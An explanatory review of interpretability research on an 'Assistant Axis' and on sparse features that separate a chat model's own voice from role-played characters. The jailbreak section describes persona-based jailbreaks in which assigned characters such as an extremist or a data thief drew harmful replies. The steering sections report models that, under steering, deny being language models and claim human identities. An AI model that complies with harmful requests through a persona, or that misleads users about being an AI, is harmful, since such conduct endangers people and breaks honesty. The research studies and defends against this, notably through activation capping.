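Lu and colleagues tested whether steering along the axis changes who a model claims to be. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant's end, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models usually still identify as an AI when they adopt such roles, so steering had room to change that. For each role, the researchers combined four system prompts with five questions: who the model was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing. They added the steering vector in a middle layer at every token, and DeepSeek-V3 classified the replies.

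Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, playing an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Playing a debugger, also under steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. Gemma seldom claimed to be human and more often invented a nonhuman identity, while Llama's new identities were split evenly between human and nonhuman.

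Stronger steering often shifted Llama and Gemma towards mystical, theatrical prose, however mundane the role, and Qwen did the same at extreme strengths. Gemma, playing a judge, declared, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Anthropic suggests that this may be what "average role-playing" looks like when exaggerated. That fits how the axis is made, since averaging hundreds of characters leaves what they share. The axis may therefore partly encode a theatrical style of writing.

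The same steering changed what models said about the role-play. When Llama was told to act as an engineer and asked whether it was a large language model, it normally replied that it was one, "but I'm also an engineer". With steering, it said, "No, I am not a large language model." The character may have replaced the Assistant, but an Assistant that had become more committed to its performance could give the same answer. The experiment shows that the axis can affect whether a model acknowledges being an AI, but not whether the Assistant is still active when the model denies it.

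Lu and colleagues tested steering in the other direction with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each prompt assigned the model a character likely to help with something harmful, such as a violent extremist or a data thief. They ran 1,100 combinations of character and question across 44 categories of harm. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a character.

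Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but the models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful replies only slightly, perhaps because the jailbreaks had already moved the models most of the way in that direction.

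Yoo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Qwen with a different jailbreak. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with an average of 51.1% of harmful requests across nine languages. Strong steering towards the Assistant lowered this average to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to 57.7%.

The replies that Lu and colleagues print suggest that steering a model towards the Assistant's end of the axis can change its behaviour without making it step out of character and say who is speaking. Gemma, given the part of a sadist, explained that it was an AI and could not engage in harmful behaviour, which is close to an out-of-character aside. But Llama, playing a scientist who rejects contrary evidence, still spoke of its own research project under steering, only in a blander tone. Qwen, as the head of a trafficking ring, answered a question about finding victims with general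 advice on recruiting staff. These are selected examples and do not show how common each response was.

### A floor under the projection

Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which they call activation capping. It changes an activation only if its projection is below a chosen floor, τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With a floor of 2 in the worked example, the projection of the activation (2, 2) is 1.26 too low. The formula moves the activation by 1.26 along v to about (3.09, 1.38), which projects to exactly 2. The Assistant's average does not move because its projection, 2.98, is already above the floor. The formula moves activations only along the axis, so their components perpendicular to it do not change.

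In practice, capping had to cover several layers. The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in both cases in the later part of the network. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from their earlier replies, which was close to the default Assistant's average. Many ordinary replies are therefore presumably shifted slightly, even though the method is meant to leave normal behaviour unchanged.

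Lu and colleagues report that capping cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose the one that did best on these tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts. Capping along the difference of means also reduced harmful replies more than capping along the first component.

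Capping did not stop role-play entirely. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. The capped model was still willing to play the part, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This behaviour is consistent with an Assistant that plays a role while keeping its own standards. However, because capping was active throughout, the behaviour does not show that an uncapped model represents the Assistant and the broker at the same time.

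### Where the axis comes from

The axis separates post-trained Assistants from characters, but post-training need not have created it. Lu and colleagues looked for it in base models.

The base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the role-play replies that the post-trained version had written, and the component analysis was repeated on its activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the post-trained model, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The base model could therefore already distinguish Assistant-like text from the other characters' replies. But both versions processed the same text, and the base model could make this distinction without having an Assistant character of its own.

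Lu and colleagues tested more directly what the direction does before post-training by using the axis from post-trained Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models. Because base models do not reliably answer questions, the researchers supplied openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" and generated 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength.

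In both models, the imagined speakers towards the Assistant end of the axis were more often therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less likely to call themselves creative or curious.

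Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pre-training text and gains further associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* supports the general idea with evidence from trait directions, which appear very early in pre-training. Vectors extracted from a base model still steer models post-trained from it. The paper therefore describes the Assistant as more like a particular arrangement of existing traits than something new.

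This history makes an aside harder to interpret. If the Assistant's end of the axis partly represents a calm, helpful professional, then a character can move towards it without leaving the story. The projection could rise when the lighthouse keeper patiently explains to an apprentice how to trim a wick, even though he never mentions AI. It might also move less than expected when he says "I'm an AI" in a playful aside in his own dialect.

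### One model, many languages

The published axis comes entirely from English. Yoo and colleagues used translated prompts to extract a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Across the 30 other languages, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

Random variation accounts for only part of this, since two separate extractions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. Languages that make up a larger share of the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Their axes were also longer, meaning the Assistant's average was further from the characters'. Chinese was an exception, as its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one but was the longest of all. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-speaking Assistant may be defined partly by rule-following, because Qwen's developer is Chinese and its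 models avoid some political topics in Chinese.

They also projected the model's ordinary replies in each language onto the English axis. English was the only language whose average was above the floor that Lu and colleagues had set for capping. In the other 30 languages, capping would have changed the average activation even though nobody had asked the model to play a role. Low-resource languages were generally furthest below the floor.

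Matching the axis to the language of the conversation had a small effect on steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with an axis from that language than with the English axis. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no human checked them, so translation quality could explain some of the differences between languages.

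A low projection therefore does not by itself show that a model is in character. The default Assistant may score lower on the English axis when it replies in Swahili than when it replies in English, even though it is not role-playing in either case. For the lighthouse conversation, the appropriate comparison is the same model answering as itself in the same language.

### An angel and a demon at the same distance

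The projection measures how far a model is from its default along a single direction, so it cannot identify the character the model is playing. In the worked example, an angel could have the activation (2.5, 6.5) and a demon (−1.5, −0.5). Both project to −1.05, like the average role, although they are 8.06 apart, twice the distance between the Assistant and the average role. Capping at 2 would move both by about (2.65, −1.52), without changing the distance between them.

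Lu and colleagues found that the further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with a harmful request in its second. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 different harmful requests. The correlation between distance and compliance was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, which corresponds to about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely complied. Further out, compliance also depended on the character. The demon gave harmful replies more often than the angel, although the two were at similar distances.

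The axis therefore complements the trait vectors, and a researcher studying the cruel lighthouse keeper could plot projections onto both. If the keeper repents in character, the evil projection should fall while the axis projection stays low. If the model steps out of the story, the evil projection should also fall, but the axis projection should rise.

The visibility of that rise will depend on the role. Hermits lie near the far end of persona space in Llama, so a solitary lighthouse keeper may start a long way from the Assistant, while a consultant starts close to it. If the consultant's lines in the worked example projected to 2.5, a complete return to the Assistant would raise the value by only 0.48, compared with 4.03 for a character at the average of all roles. A small change at the bracket could therefore mean that the model barely detected the aside, or only that the character was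 already close to the Assistant.

The projection can also change for reasons unrelated to the speaker, because a change along any direction that is not at right angles to the axis will shift it. If a direction for formal language had a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the axis, ten extra units of formality would raise the projection by 3. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of sparse features in role-play, tries to correct for this when it steers a model with individual features. It estimates how much of the resulting shift comes merely from the features' overlap with a similar axis and subtracts that part. It treats its axis "only as a measurement scale" and does not claim to have found a unique direction for the Assistant.

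Lu and colleagues also think it likely that a straight line misses some of what makes up the Assistant, and that some of it exists in the model's weights without appearing explicitly in the activations. Even if the keeper's lines and the aside had the same projection onto the axis, the model might still represent the two speakers differently.

### Partial role-play and the aside

Partial role-play is the category closest to an aside. In one example from Lu and colleagues, a system prompt tells Gemma to be a psychologist, and the user asks its name. Gemma replies, "You can call me Dr. Lex", and then explains that, as an AI, it has no real name. It switches from the character to the Assistant within a few words, without any steering.

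A reply like this should receive a 2 under the grading scheme because it mentions being an AI. It would therefore be left out of the axis, which uses only full role-play and the default Assistant. This keeps mixed replies out of both ends, but it also leaves the method with no examples of a reply moving from one speaker to the other.

Partial role-play also includes replies in which a single speaker blends the Assistant with the character. Qwen, asked to be a nutritionist, introduced itself as "your AI Nutritionist" and continued in that role. This reply and one in which a character is followed by an aside would both receive a 2, and averaging over the tokens makes them harder to tell apart. In the worked example, 200 tokens from a blended speaker might each project to 0.74. A reply with 111 tokens at the characters' average of −1.05 and 89 at the Assistant's average of 2.98 would also have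 a mean of 0.74, although none of its tokens would be near that value. Projections of individual tokens would show the difference.

The distinction between full and partial role-play also affects how to interpret the first component of persona space. Lu and colleagues included vectors for both in that analysis, so some of the variation along the component may come from whether the replies mention being an AI. The axis itself does not mix the two kinds of role-play, but it contrasts an Assistant that is free to call itself an AI with characters that never do. Part of the distance between them could therefore reflect statements about being an AI, and an aside that makes such a statement would raise the projection almost by definition.

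The steering experiment connects the axis to the boundary between partial and full role-play. It used 50 roles that models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. Steering the models moderately away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on the role completely. The experiment applied this steering from outside at every token, so it doesn't show whether a model's own activations move toward the Assistant just before it writes a spontaneous aside.

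A model in full role-play may still be able to step out of character. Llama often adopted a human identity without any steering. Playing a planner, it gave its name as Ethan Thompson and described a career in strategy, with no hint that it was an AI. But when the researchers asked it directly whether it was role-playing, this time while it was playing an economist, it said that it was. Lu and colleagues note this as a general tendency in Llama. The grade of 3 means only that one reply didn't mention being an AI, and the model may mention it when asked the next question.

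## Features that separate speaking as a character from speaking about one

The Assistant Axis reduces each activation to a single number, but a model could keep some signs of the Assistant active during a role-play and drop others. Sparse features can show such a mixture. *Many Are My Names* (Adelaide Danilov et al., University of Luxembourg, August 2026) uses them to compare how Gemma-3-4B, a small Google chat model with 34 layers, answers as itself, answers as a character and writes a story about characters. Steering with some of the features makes the model comment on a role instead of playing it. These comments resemble the lighthouse aside, although the study did not collect any spontaneous asides.

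### Three kinds of reply

In the Assistant setting, Gemma received a user's message without further instructions. In the role-play setting, it spoke as one of four characters assigned by a system prompt: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot in a factory; or a dog called Poppy. In the story setting, it wrote about characters rather than speaking as them, because the user asked for a story on an everyday topic in which a character expresses an emotion.

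Danilov and colleagues chose emotional messages because they expected strong feelings to make the speakers easier to tell apart. They started from 100 everyday messages and varied each one by 25 emotions and three targets: the model, the user or someone else. That gave 7,500 messages for the Assistant and 30,000 for the four characters. Another 5,000 requests combined 200 story topics with the 25 emotions. Gemma wrote 50 tokens in response to each of the 42,500 prompts, which left little room for a character to settle into a scene and then leave it. For example, when a user announced that an airline had agreed to pay for a broken luggage handle, the Assistant offered congratulations, the janitor did so while wiping a shelf, and the dog wagged its whole body.

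### Choosing the features

The researchers used published sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features per layer and recorded activity at layers 9, 17 and 22. They looked at only a few tokens, where they expected information about the speaker to be concentrated. Five of these are between the user's message and the reply: an end marker, a line break, a start marker, the word "model" and another line break. The others are every "you" in the user's message and every "I" in the reply. The researchers therefore chose the features without using most of the words in a reply, which is where an aside would appear.

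A feature also had to be active in a minimum share of the relevant samples. Sparse autoencoders tend to split one concept across several features, and Danilov and colleagues assumed an average of 2.5. Each feature would then be active in about 1/2.5, or 40%, of the relevant samples, so they used 40% as the minimum for the five boundary tokens. They set the minimum for pronouns at 60% because a feature has more chances to be active in a text with several pronouns. With two pronouns, a 40% chance at each becomes 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 64%. These minimums must have applied within a setting, because one surviving feature is active only in stories, which make up 12% of the data.

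Another filter removed features that were about equally common everywhere. For each feature, the researchers took its density (the percentage of samples in which it was active) for the Assistant, each of the four characters and the stories. They then calculated how evenly those six densities were spread:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 6

Here pᵢ is one density divided by the sum of all six. The result is 1 if all six densities are equal and 0 if the feature is active in only one category. Danilov and colleagues discarded anything above 0.95. A feature that is always active for the Assistant and the four characters but never in stories scores 0.90 and is kept. If it were also active in a fifth of the stories, it would score 0.955 and the filter would remove it. The filter removes many of the features that role-plays, stories and the Assistant share, which matters for the study's main conclusion.

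The researchers also dropped boundary features that disappeared when they reworded the instructions. They then steered Gemma with each remaining feature:

h ← h + α · m · d

In this formula, d is the feature's direction, m is the feature's highest activation in the data, and α is 2 or −2. Setting α to 2 adds twice that maximum at every token, far more than ordinary text produces. Danilov and colleagues chose this strength to make the effects easy to read and do not interpret the size of the effects.

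The researchers used each feature to steer the model in two directions on 12 prompts: four about the Assistant's identity, four that assigned a character and four that requested a story. They generated three replies per prompt in each direction, for a total of 72. Another language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared these with 36 unsteered replies. The researchers kept a feature if Qwen found its effect in at least 10 of 12 replies for at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and direction. They then read Qwen's description and labeled the feature.

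Danilov and colleagues checked the judge by having a person classify 191 steered replies without seeing its verdicts. The judge found 98% of the effects that the person found, and about 10% of the effects it reported were false positives. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of the replies. This is good evidence that the judge can tell when a described effect is present. The description is more open to doubt, because they told the judge that a feature does one coherent thing and asked it to find what that was. They added this instruction after the judge had tended to invent a separate effect for each group of replies.

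Of the features active at the chosen tokens, 108 of 11,755 were kept in the first of the three layers, 225 of 31,357 in the second, and 196 of 26,364 in the third. The table shows the four main types.

| Type | What steering adds | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | vivid, literary prose | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | a manner, such as childlike or formal | 5 | 48 | 36 |
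| Concept | a subject, such as dogs or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | the Assistant's commentary, habits or identity | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The other features affect matters such as punctuation and grammar, carry leftover emotion from the dataset or have no clear effect.

### Features that make the model comment on the role

Four of the Assistant-inducing features make the full Assistant persona appear and comment on the character. Danilov and colleagues call these "A-summon" features (A for Assistant) and found them only at layer 9. In one test, they told Gemma to be Lyra, an elven archivist in a fantasy library, and asked about her work. Without steering, the model answered as Lyra and described herself at length. With feature 17452, it wrote, "Okay, let's start with the assumption that you are Lyra, an elven archivist," and began to analyse her personality.

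| Feature | What the model does under steering | Density: Assistant | Density: characters | Density: stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3274 | describes what playing the part would feel like | 2.4% | 3.2–45.4% | 75.6% |
| 14298 | offers a list of further options | 31.1% | 31.1–58.3% | 8.7% |
| 17452 | explains how to play the part or write the story | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 25147 | comments enthusiastically and draws attention to itself | 24.5% | 3.1–62.2% | 32.4% |

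None of the four features is mainly active in ordinary Assistant replies, so reading them as detectors of the Assistant would be a mistake. They are more common where the model has a part to play or a story to write and could comment on that task. Feature 17452, for example, is active in every requested story but never in ordinary Assistant replies.

Steering might produce the commentary by damaging the instruction that assigned the character. Danilov and colleagues tested this in longer conversations, where the character had already replied before steering began. Steering features 3274, 17452 and 25147 still brought in the Assistant, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. Steering feature 14298 did not bring in the Assistant.

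Suppose that the user's third message in the lighthouse conversation, about the boat that never comes, occupies tokens 121 to 140 and the reply begins at token 146. Steering only from token 146 onwards should leave the model speaking as the keeper. Steering at tokens 121 to 140 changes the keys and values that those tokens store in the layers above, which the model uses when it writes the reply. Whether the model plays the keeper or comments on him therefore seems to depend partly on how it processes the user's message before replying.

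*The Assistant in Disguise*, a forum summary of the study, suggests that the A-summon features may represent tasks. On this reading, when the task changes, the model stops constructing the character and the default Assistant remains. This would explain why the features are active in stories and why steering has to reach a user message. It would also resemble the router view, in that the aside would be a new choice of persona.

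The idea fits an aside at the start of a reply better than one in the middle. If the keeper talked about oil for three sentences and then broke off to say he was an AI, no new user message would separate the keeper's words from the AI's. The finding also comes from strong steering, not ordinary activity. Feature 25147 was active in 62.2% of the janitor's samples and 57.3% of the teacher's, yet the replies the paper prints from them stay in character. If a researcher saw this feature rise before the lighthouse aside, they could not assume that it had caused the aside.

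### Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov and colleagues expected to find a feature for the Assistant's speaking style because it is so recognisable, but none survived their filters. They concluded that this style appears when the model is not in what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, an internal regime in which it writes from inside a scene. In Gemma, they connect this mode with two narrative features at layer 9, numbers 4360 and 133.

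The table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active on at least one token. The last row shows a similar feature that the researchers later found in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Requested stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3% | 100% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
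| Llama 101460 | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Feature 4360 is active at only 1% to 3% of tokens, mainly at the line break just before the reply. When active, it is about as strong for the Assistant as for the characters. Danilov and colleagues call it a "launch gate" and tie it to the user's request because it is much rarer when the model merely continues a story. Feature 133 stays active over continuous stretches of a character's speech, covering 21% to 43% of tokens, so they call it a "speech carrier".

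Feature 133 would be the more useful of the two to plot through the lighthouse conversation. It might be active during the keeper's lines, inactive in the aside and active again in the fourth turn. But it was also inactive in more than half of Jane's samples, although she was in character throughout. Danilov and colleagues attribute this to her style, which is the closest of the four to the Assistant's. An inactive feature 133 may therefore mean that the character is speaking plainly, as the keeper does in "Six days late."

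Steering shows a similar gap between immersion and speaking in character. With feature 133 turned down, Lyra's scene-setting disappeared and she said, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." Danilov and colleagues describe this as the Assistant attempting a part instead of the model generating the character. The style did become more like the Assistant's, but the speaker still claimed to be Lyra and did not mention AI. With the feature turned up, the model switched to third-person narration about Lyra's fingers tracing a silver ornament on an old book, rather than simply becoming a more convincing Lyra. When asked for its own name under the same steering, Gemma wrote that it was an AI, then began describing sunlight and feelings.

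Suppressing feature 4360 had a weaker effect. When asked for a story, the model announced that a short story would follow, then wrote one that was still fairly atmospheric. Suppressing both features together had the strongest effect. The researchers do not claim that these are the only features involved or that the mode needs either of them.

The Assistant also sometimes enters the mode without steering. Feature 133 was active most often when users expressed stress (23% of samples) or anger (16.2%), and it was active in about 6% of samples with playful messages. When a user called Gemma a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument about a shared drive, Gemma began by adjusting its "digital spectacles" and humming, though it still spoke as a digital helper trying to solve the user's problem. Suppressing the feature restored an ordinary offer of help.

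Brackets don't reliably show whether Gemma is speaking as a character or about one. Gemma describes the oracle's spectacles in brackets, and it often opens a character's reply with a bracketed stage direction. In the lighthouse transcript, however, the bracket opens a comment from outside the story. Activations measured at the opening bracket could reflect either use, so a researcher would need to track them through the words inside.

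### Narrative features against the Assistant

Features 4360 and 133 are part of a larger pattern. Steering negatively with 11 of the 92 narrative features across the three layers made the model more like the Assistant. In some cases this added commentary, and in others it gave characters the Assistant's manners. Steering negatively with four of the 15 Assistant-inducing features made the writing more narrative. No other types of feature had this relationship.

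To check this without relying on the judge, Danilov and colleagues built a direction from the Assistant to the four characters, following Lu and colleagues. Gemma answered 40 neutral prompts once as itself and once as a character, and the researchers subtracted the average activation for the Assistant answers from the average for the character answers. They then steered each of the 11 narrative features up and down in role-play replies to other prompts, and measured how far apart the results lay along this direction. The steering strengths were one quarter and one half of the typical peak activation, much lower than in the earlier tests.

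To remove the part of each shift that comes merely from a feature's overlap with the direction, the researchers used 40 random sparse features as a baseline and calculated:

z = (observed separation − separation expected from overlap) / spread among random features

Suppose steering one feature up and steering it down produce activations 8 units apart. If random features with the same overlap produce an average separation of 2 units, with a standard deviation of 3, then z is (8 − 2)/3 = 2.

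All 11 features moved the model towards the characters when turned up and towards the Assistant when turned down. Their best z-scores ranged from 1.0 to 3.7. A score of 3.7 is strong, but 1.0 is unremarkable, since about one in six random features would score at least that high if their scores followed a bell curve. The paper's very small p-values (below 10⁻⁶ at most layers) show that each effect was consistent across the 40 prompts. They don't measure how many other features would have the same effect.

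For most of the features at layer 9, the separation was largest at layer 20. One exception, feature 2368, had the opposite of the expected effect until layer 21. The Assistant-inducing features were less consistent. Feature 2439, which makes the model reassure users that it is there to help, moved the model towards the Assistant as expected (z = −3.4). But feature 220, which makes characters describe themselves in AI-like terms, moved the model towards the characters (z = 2.6). Danilov and colleagues attribute this to feature 220's similarity to one of the narrative features. A model can evidently talk like an AI without being close to the default Assistant, as it might when playing a robot.

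As a separate control, the researchers steered Gemma with 50 random directions per layer, scaled to match the real features, to test whether any sufficiently strong steering would produce the same labels. Many had effects consistent enough to pass the judge's test (36, 30 and 20 at the three layers), so passing it is not much evidence that a feature has a specific function. The type of effect is better evidence, because 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed had no coherent label, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. Only 3% of the passing random directions at layer 17, and none at the other layers, had a narrative effect, and none at any layer was Assistant-inducing.

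That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few features induce the Assistant in any case. If random directions did so as often as the real features, we would expect about three among the 36 at layer 9 and fewer than one at each of the other layers. The control therefore offers some support for the early features, including the A-summon group, and almost none for the later ones.

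### What stays active in character

The remaining 11 Assistant-inducing features belong to the Assistant itself more clearly than the A-summon features do. Six are "A-trait" features, which give a character the Assistant's habits without changing who the character claims to be. Under feature 972, Lyra stays in her library but keeps asking whether the user has any questions. The other five are "A-nature" features, which introduce the Assistant's identity. Depending on the feature, a character may become an overeager helper or call itself a language model.

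On average, the A-trait features were active in 81.8% of Assistant samples and 56.6% of role-play samples. They were almost always inactive in stories. The next table gives the densities of three A-trait features followed by two A-nature features.

| Feature and layer | Effect of steering | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143, layer 17 | comforts the user | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
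| 972, layer 17 | asks if there are questions | 85.1% | 89.9% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.9% | 0% |
| 1417, layer 22 | mentions having a task | 71.2% | 6.1% | 22.2% | 90.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2575, layer 9 | speaks as an AI | 94.9% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 98.9% | 47.0% | 21.1% |
| 794, layer 22 | identifies as Google's Gemma | 86.2% | 11.0% | 22.2% | 67.7% | 28.4% | 0% |

The average for role-play hides large differences between characters. Across the six A-trait features, the mean density is about 74% for the robot and 29% for the dog. The robot's figures could be high because the character, like the Assistant, is a machine with a task. A feature for being an AI was also active in almost half of the dog's samples, which is more surprising.

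Density also counts a faint activation the same as a strong one. Feature 794 was active in 11.0% of the janitor's samples, but on average it was about 25 times as strong for the Assistant. Even the comforting feature, which was active in nearly every sample, was about twice as strong for the Assistant as for the dog. A character may keep many of the Assistant's features at lower strength.

Danilov and colleagues also compared all the selected features across settings. They counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. A feature with averages of 10 for the Assistant, 6 in role-play and 1 in stories would be present in the first two. By this measure, the Assistant and the role-plays shared 30, 44 and 24 features at the three layers, while the Assistant and the stories shared 1, 7 and 4.

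The characters grew more distinct with depth. At layer 9, the Assistant and all four characters shared 24 features, but by layer 22 they shared only nine. Features for particular subjects and manners appeared in the later layers, such as "hard work" for the janitor and "young child" for the dog. The researchers conclude that role-play characters keep a core of Assistant features and add their own, together with Immersive Simulation Mode. Characters in stories also have Immersive Simulation Mode but lack the core Assistant features.

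The evenness filter explains part of that contrast. It removed features common to the Assistant, the characters and the stories, however closely they were tied to the Assistant. Feature 2575, the only core feature with a noticeable presence in stories, was just below the limit, with an evenness of 0.949 calculated from its published densities. The core might have looked less specific to role-play if the researchers had kept the features above the limit.

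Steering provides evidence that does not depend on density. Steering the A-trait features at layers 9 and 17 changed the Assistant and the role-play characters but not the characters in stories. Some of this difference has a simpler explanation, because a character who comforts the user or asks for questions needs a user to address, and a third-person story does not contain one.

The role-play and story settings also differ in several ways. In role-play, a user shares a feeling with the character and expects an answer, whereas in a story request the user gives an instruction and the feeling belongs to someone invented. Danilov and colleagues also avoided using the same characters in both settings. In a closer test, the model would play the lighthouse keeper answering an unhappy visitor, then write a story in which the same keeper answers the same visitor.

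### The second model

Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about twice the size of Gemma-3-4B. They used layers 7, 15 and 23 and a separately trained set of sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer.

There were six A-trait and three A-nature features. Together, they were active in 74.2% of Assistant samples and 56.4% of role-play samples, but none was active in more than 0.1% of story samples. Across the three layers, the Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the role-plays but only 0, 2 and 4 with the stories. The pattern is at least as clear as in Gemma.

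Llama's feature for Immersive Simulation Mode, number 101460 at layer 15, separates the settings even more sharply than Gemma's two. It was never active in single Assistant replies, including six to prompts that had drawn theatrical replies from Gemma, but it became active when emotional conversations went on for several turns. Llama still spoke as the character Lyra when the researchers turned the feature down or up. With it turned down, she introduced herself as an expert in "information management, classification, and retrieval", and with it turned up, she said she was honoured to serve in a magnificent library.

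The Llama replication makes it unlikely that the results come from a quirk of Gemma or its autoencoders. But it reuses the same emotional messages, characters and filters, so it cannot rule out problems with those. The reported Llama results also include no A-summon features, so the evidence for these features, which are the closest to an aside, comes only from Gemma.

### An actor or shared parts

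The core features are active when the model speaks as a character and nearly absent when it narrates, and steering them changes how characters behave. This is the kind of signal one would expect if the Assistant were an actor playing the keeper. The results would be hard to explain if the character completely replaced the Assistant, at least for the four characters in the study.

*The Assistant in Disguise* speculates that when a user says "You are a pirate", the model replaces some of the Assistant's default traits. Others remain, perhaps because safety training keeps them in place or because they allow the model to "snap back" from the role-play. If so, the model would not need to rebuild the Assistant from nothing for the lighthouse aside. But the study did not measure a model snapping back, and the post leaves open whether the remaining traits survive a long conversation.

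Several speakers could share features without any one of them playing the others. Jane comforts an unhappy pupil because kind teachers do that, and the Assistant comforts an unhappy user for a similar reason. If both draw on a feature for comforting people, calling it an Assistant feature reflects where the researchers found it most active.

Marks and colleagues expect this kind of reuse, because in their model the Assistant draws on personas learned in pre-training. They cite work showing that features for Amazon's Alexa and for computer-controlled characters in video games are often active in ordinary chats with an AI assistant. They also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than features learned in post-training. If so, Danilov and colleagues could be overestimating how much different speakers have in common, because they keep only features with readable effects.

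A-nature features are better evidence for the actor than A-trait features, because a character such as a dog or a janitor has no reason to represent itself as an AI. But whatever the character, the user is still messaging a chatbot, and the marker before every reply still labels the speaker "model". An A-nature feature might encode only that the text is a chatbot's reply, even if no separate Assistant is deciding how the dog should behave.

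It is also unclear how much the features affect behaviour at their normal strength. Adding a large amount of one can change a character, but Danilov and colleagues found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. They suggest that other features carry the same information or that the model recovers it from other tokens. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the faint AI feature in the dog's replies affects anything. Removing the whole core at once would be a better test. If the model could then no longer step out of the role when asked, this would support the idea that the core keeps the Assistant available.

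Danilov and colleagues leave open whether the characters are altered versions of the Assistant, separate speakers built partly from the same components, or something in between. Their results show continuity in the features, which is consistent with all three.

### Evidence from larger models

Anthropic reported related features in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model, in a preliminary note in its *Circuits Updates* (2025). The researchers told the model that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that this was a problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. Their attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output, contained features for a child speaking and others for the Assistant role-playing on instruction.

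This is closer to the actor account than a shared feature for comforting people, because the model appears to represent the act of playing a part as well as the part itself. If the same held for the lighthouse keeper, one feature might represent the old man's voice and another might mark the conversation as a performance. The second could stay active during an aside about whether to continue. But the graph covers only one short prompt. When the researchers steered with only the first feature, the model said it was five years old, so it did not seem to need an instruction to role-play in order to speak as a child.

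*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with a combination of features related to deception and role-play. Suppressing these features made the model much more likely to generate claims that it had experiences, while amplifying them led to emphatic statements that it was only a program. If "role-play" simply meant distance from the Assistant, one would expect the opposite. Because the experiment combined the two kinds of feature, it does not show what the role-play features do on their own. A comment on *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* quotes another possible explanation from a critical paper, that the steering moves the model into a different state of belief.

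Features that researchers select from role-play prompts may have other uses. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues combined such features into a steering vector meant to improve models' reasoning. Telling a model that it is a mathematician may activate knowledge and careful habits without immersing it much in a scene. A "role-play" label is therefore weak evidence that a feature would change during an aside.

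In *Persona Explorer*, Demir (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from the same family as Danilov and colleagues' main one. Assistant-like roles and more theatrical ones lay at opposite ends of the main direction of variation. Conversations that drifted from the Assistant in Lu and colleagues' work also moved along this direction. The five-week student project did not test for an Assistant core, but it suggests that sparse features separate these roles in larger models too.

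Anthropic also uses sparse features to examine its most capable models. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers typically start from transcripts of worrying behaviour and look for active features, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety and abilities, they used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. Comparing prompts where a keeper stays in character with prompts where the keeper steps out could similarly identify features for an aside.

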